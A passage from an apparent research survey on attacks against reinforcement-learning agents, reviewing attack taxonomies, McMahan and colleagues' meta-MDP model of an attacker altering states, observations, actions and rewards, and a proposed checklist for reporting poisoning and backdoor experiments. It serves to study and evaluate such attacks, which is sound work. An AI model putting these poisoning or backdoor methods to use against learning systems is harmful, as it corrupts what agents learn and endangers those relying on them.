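Demontis and colleagues aim to help designers match defences to threats. They describe each attacker by goal, knowledge and capabilities, and list about 50 attacks in one table. Its columns include whether the attack happens during or after training, what the attacker changes, what the attacker knows, and how the victim updates its policy.

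A designer whose agent learns from recorded data can use such a table to rule out attacks that require a live connection, but only if the labels are right. The entry for Ma and colleagues shows how a wrong label can mislead the designer. The table also omits how much each attack has to alter, so an attack that alters every step looks the same as one that alters one step in a thousand.

The survey separately calls for a consistent evaluation framework. Reports on attacks would include the size of the changes, the attack's success rate, the loss of reward, whether the attack transfers to other agents, and the safety measures for driving. They would also cover whether an attack still works under sensor noise, delays and changing weather, which existing work largely ignores. This would make reports more complete, but the survey doesn't propose a common unit for the size of a change.

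### McMahan and colleagues: the attacker's own MDP

The most mathematically unified proposal comes from McMahan and colleagues. They divide each time step into four moments at which an attacker can intervene:

1. The environment enters a state, and the attacker may move it to another.
2. The agent is about to receive an observation, and the attacker may replace it.
3. The agent has chosen an action, and the attacker may replace it.
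4. The environment has produced a reward, and the attacker may change it.

The attacker's problem then becomes another MDP, called a meta-MDP. Its state is everything that has happened so far in the current time step, and its actions are the changes the attacker may make at that moment. The attacker moves four times per step and receives a reward after the fourth move. This reward can be the agent's reward with the sign reversed, or 1 whenever the agent's action matches the target policy. Because there are four moves per step, the attacker's discount factor is the fourth root of the agent's. If the agent's is 0.9, the attacker's is about 0.974.

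An attacker can solve the meta-MDP with any standard MDP method to find an optimal attack that uses any combination of the four interventions. If the environment has finitely many possible rewards, the meta-MDP is only polynomially larger than the original problem, so the attacker can solve it efficiently. An attacker who doesn't know the environment or the agent's policy can learn the attack by trial and error.

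However, these results assume that the agent's policy is fixed. Even when the attacker learns over several episodes, McMahan and colleagues treat each episode as an encounter with a new victim that follows the same policy. This describes an attack on an agent that has finished learning, whereas poisoning changes what the agent learns.

Reward attacks show the difference most clearly. Suppose a trained van travels to R and serves there, and the attacker reports a reward of 0 each time. If the attacker aims to minimise the rewards the van receives, the attack succeeds completely. But the van's policy doesn't change, and it still earns 2 per step in real money. The same false rewards during training could have taught it never to go to R.

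One could extend the meta-MDP to training by adding everything the learner stores to the attacker's state. Zhang and colleagues did something similar by training an attacker that observes the agent's Q-values, as did Xu and colleagues with one that observes the victim's policy and reshapes the terrain. For a neural network, the attacker's state would have to include all the weights and often the stored experience. The guarantee that the attacker can solve the problem efficiently would no longer apply.

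McMahan and colleagues also replace costs with lists of permitted changes. The attacker may make any change on the list as often as it likes, but no others. This suits an attacker that only has to keep each false image close to the real one. It doesn't suit a limit such as "at most 100 false rewards", because the lists depend only on the current time step. To enforce that limit, the attacker's state would also have to include a count of the false rewards so far.

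When McMahan and colleagues study defence, the agent chooses its policy knowing that the attacker will respond as harmfully as possible. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard in general if the attacker can falsify observations. If observation attacks are ruled out, they show that the agent can efficiently find the best defence that depends only on the current state. This attacker again responds to a chosen policy, whereas a poisoner corrupts the process of choosing it.

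### The case against a single framework

A single scale for all attacks may be a mistake, because real attackers have different access. A customer can fake a click but can't rewrite the recommender's memory. Someone who supplies a dataset can edit every record before handing it over, but can't respond to what the agent later does. Someone who writes a malicious simulator can alter a million steps as easily as ten, and the only real downside is the risk of detection. A single measure of difficulty across all three attacks would depend mostly on the weights someone had assigned to them.

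Liu and Lai consider it reasonable to limit which target policies their attacker may choose, since replacing actions gives an attacker less power than changing the environment. A ranking that required every attacker to teach the same policies would score action poisoning as a failure in some cases. The score would be correct, but of little use to a developer whose robot has an exposed motor controller and a secure reward signal.

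This is a good argument against using the same weighting for every system, but researchers could still describe attacks in the same terms. The developer of that robot still needs to know whether the attackers in two action attacks had the same knowledge, faced similar learners and altered similar numbers of steps. If researchers reported these facts separately, readers could weight them to suit their own systems.

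### What a paper would need to report

The table lists the facts that a reader would need, with the penalty on travelling as an example.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| What the attacker alters, and where | rewards, on their way to the agent |
| When the attacker chooses each change | as soon as the reward arrives |
| Knowledge of the environment, the algorithm and the current policy | full, none and none |
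| Type of learner | online, with regret of 100 after 1,000 episodes |
| Normal range of the altered quantity | 0 to 2 |
| Steps altered, out of all steps | 100 out of 50,000 |
| Largest change and sum of changes | 9 and 900 |
| How the sum grows with longer training | with the square root of the number of episodes |
| Where the final policy matches the target | at both places |
| Return after training without and with the attack, both measured in the clean environment | 18 and 10 |

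For a backdoor, the paper would also need to report how the agent behaves with and without the trigger and how often the trigger appeared in the test. Any experiment should also test as many random changes as the attack makes, of the same size, since random changes sometimes do as much harm as a planned attack and sometimes help the agent. Researchers who simulate their attacks can record all of this.
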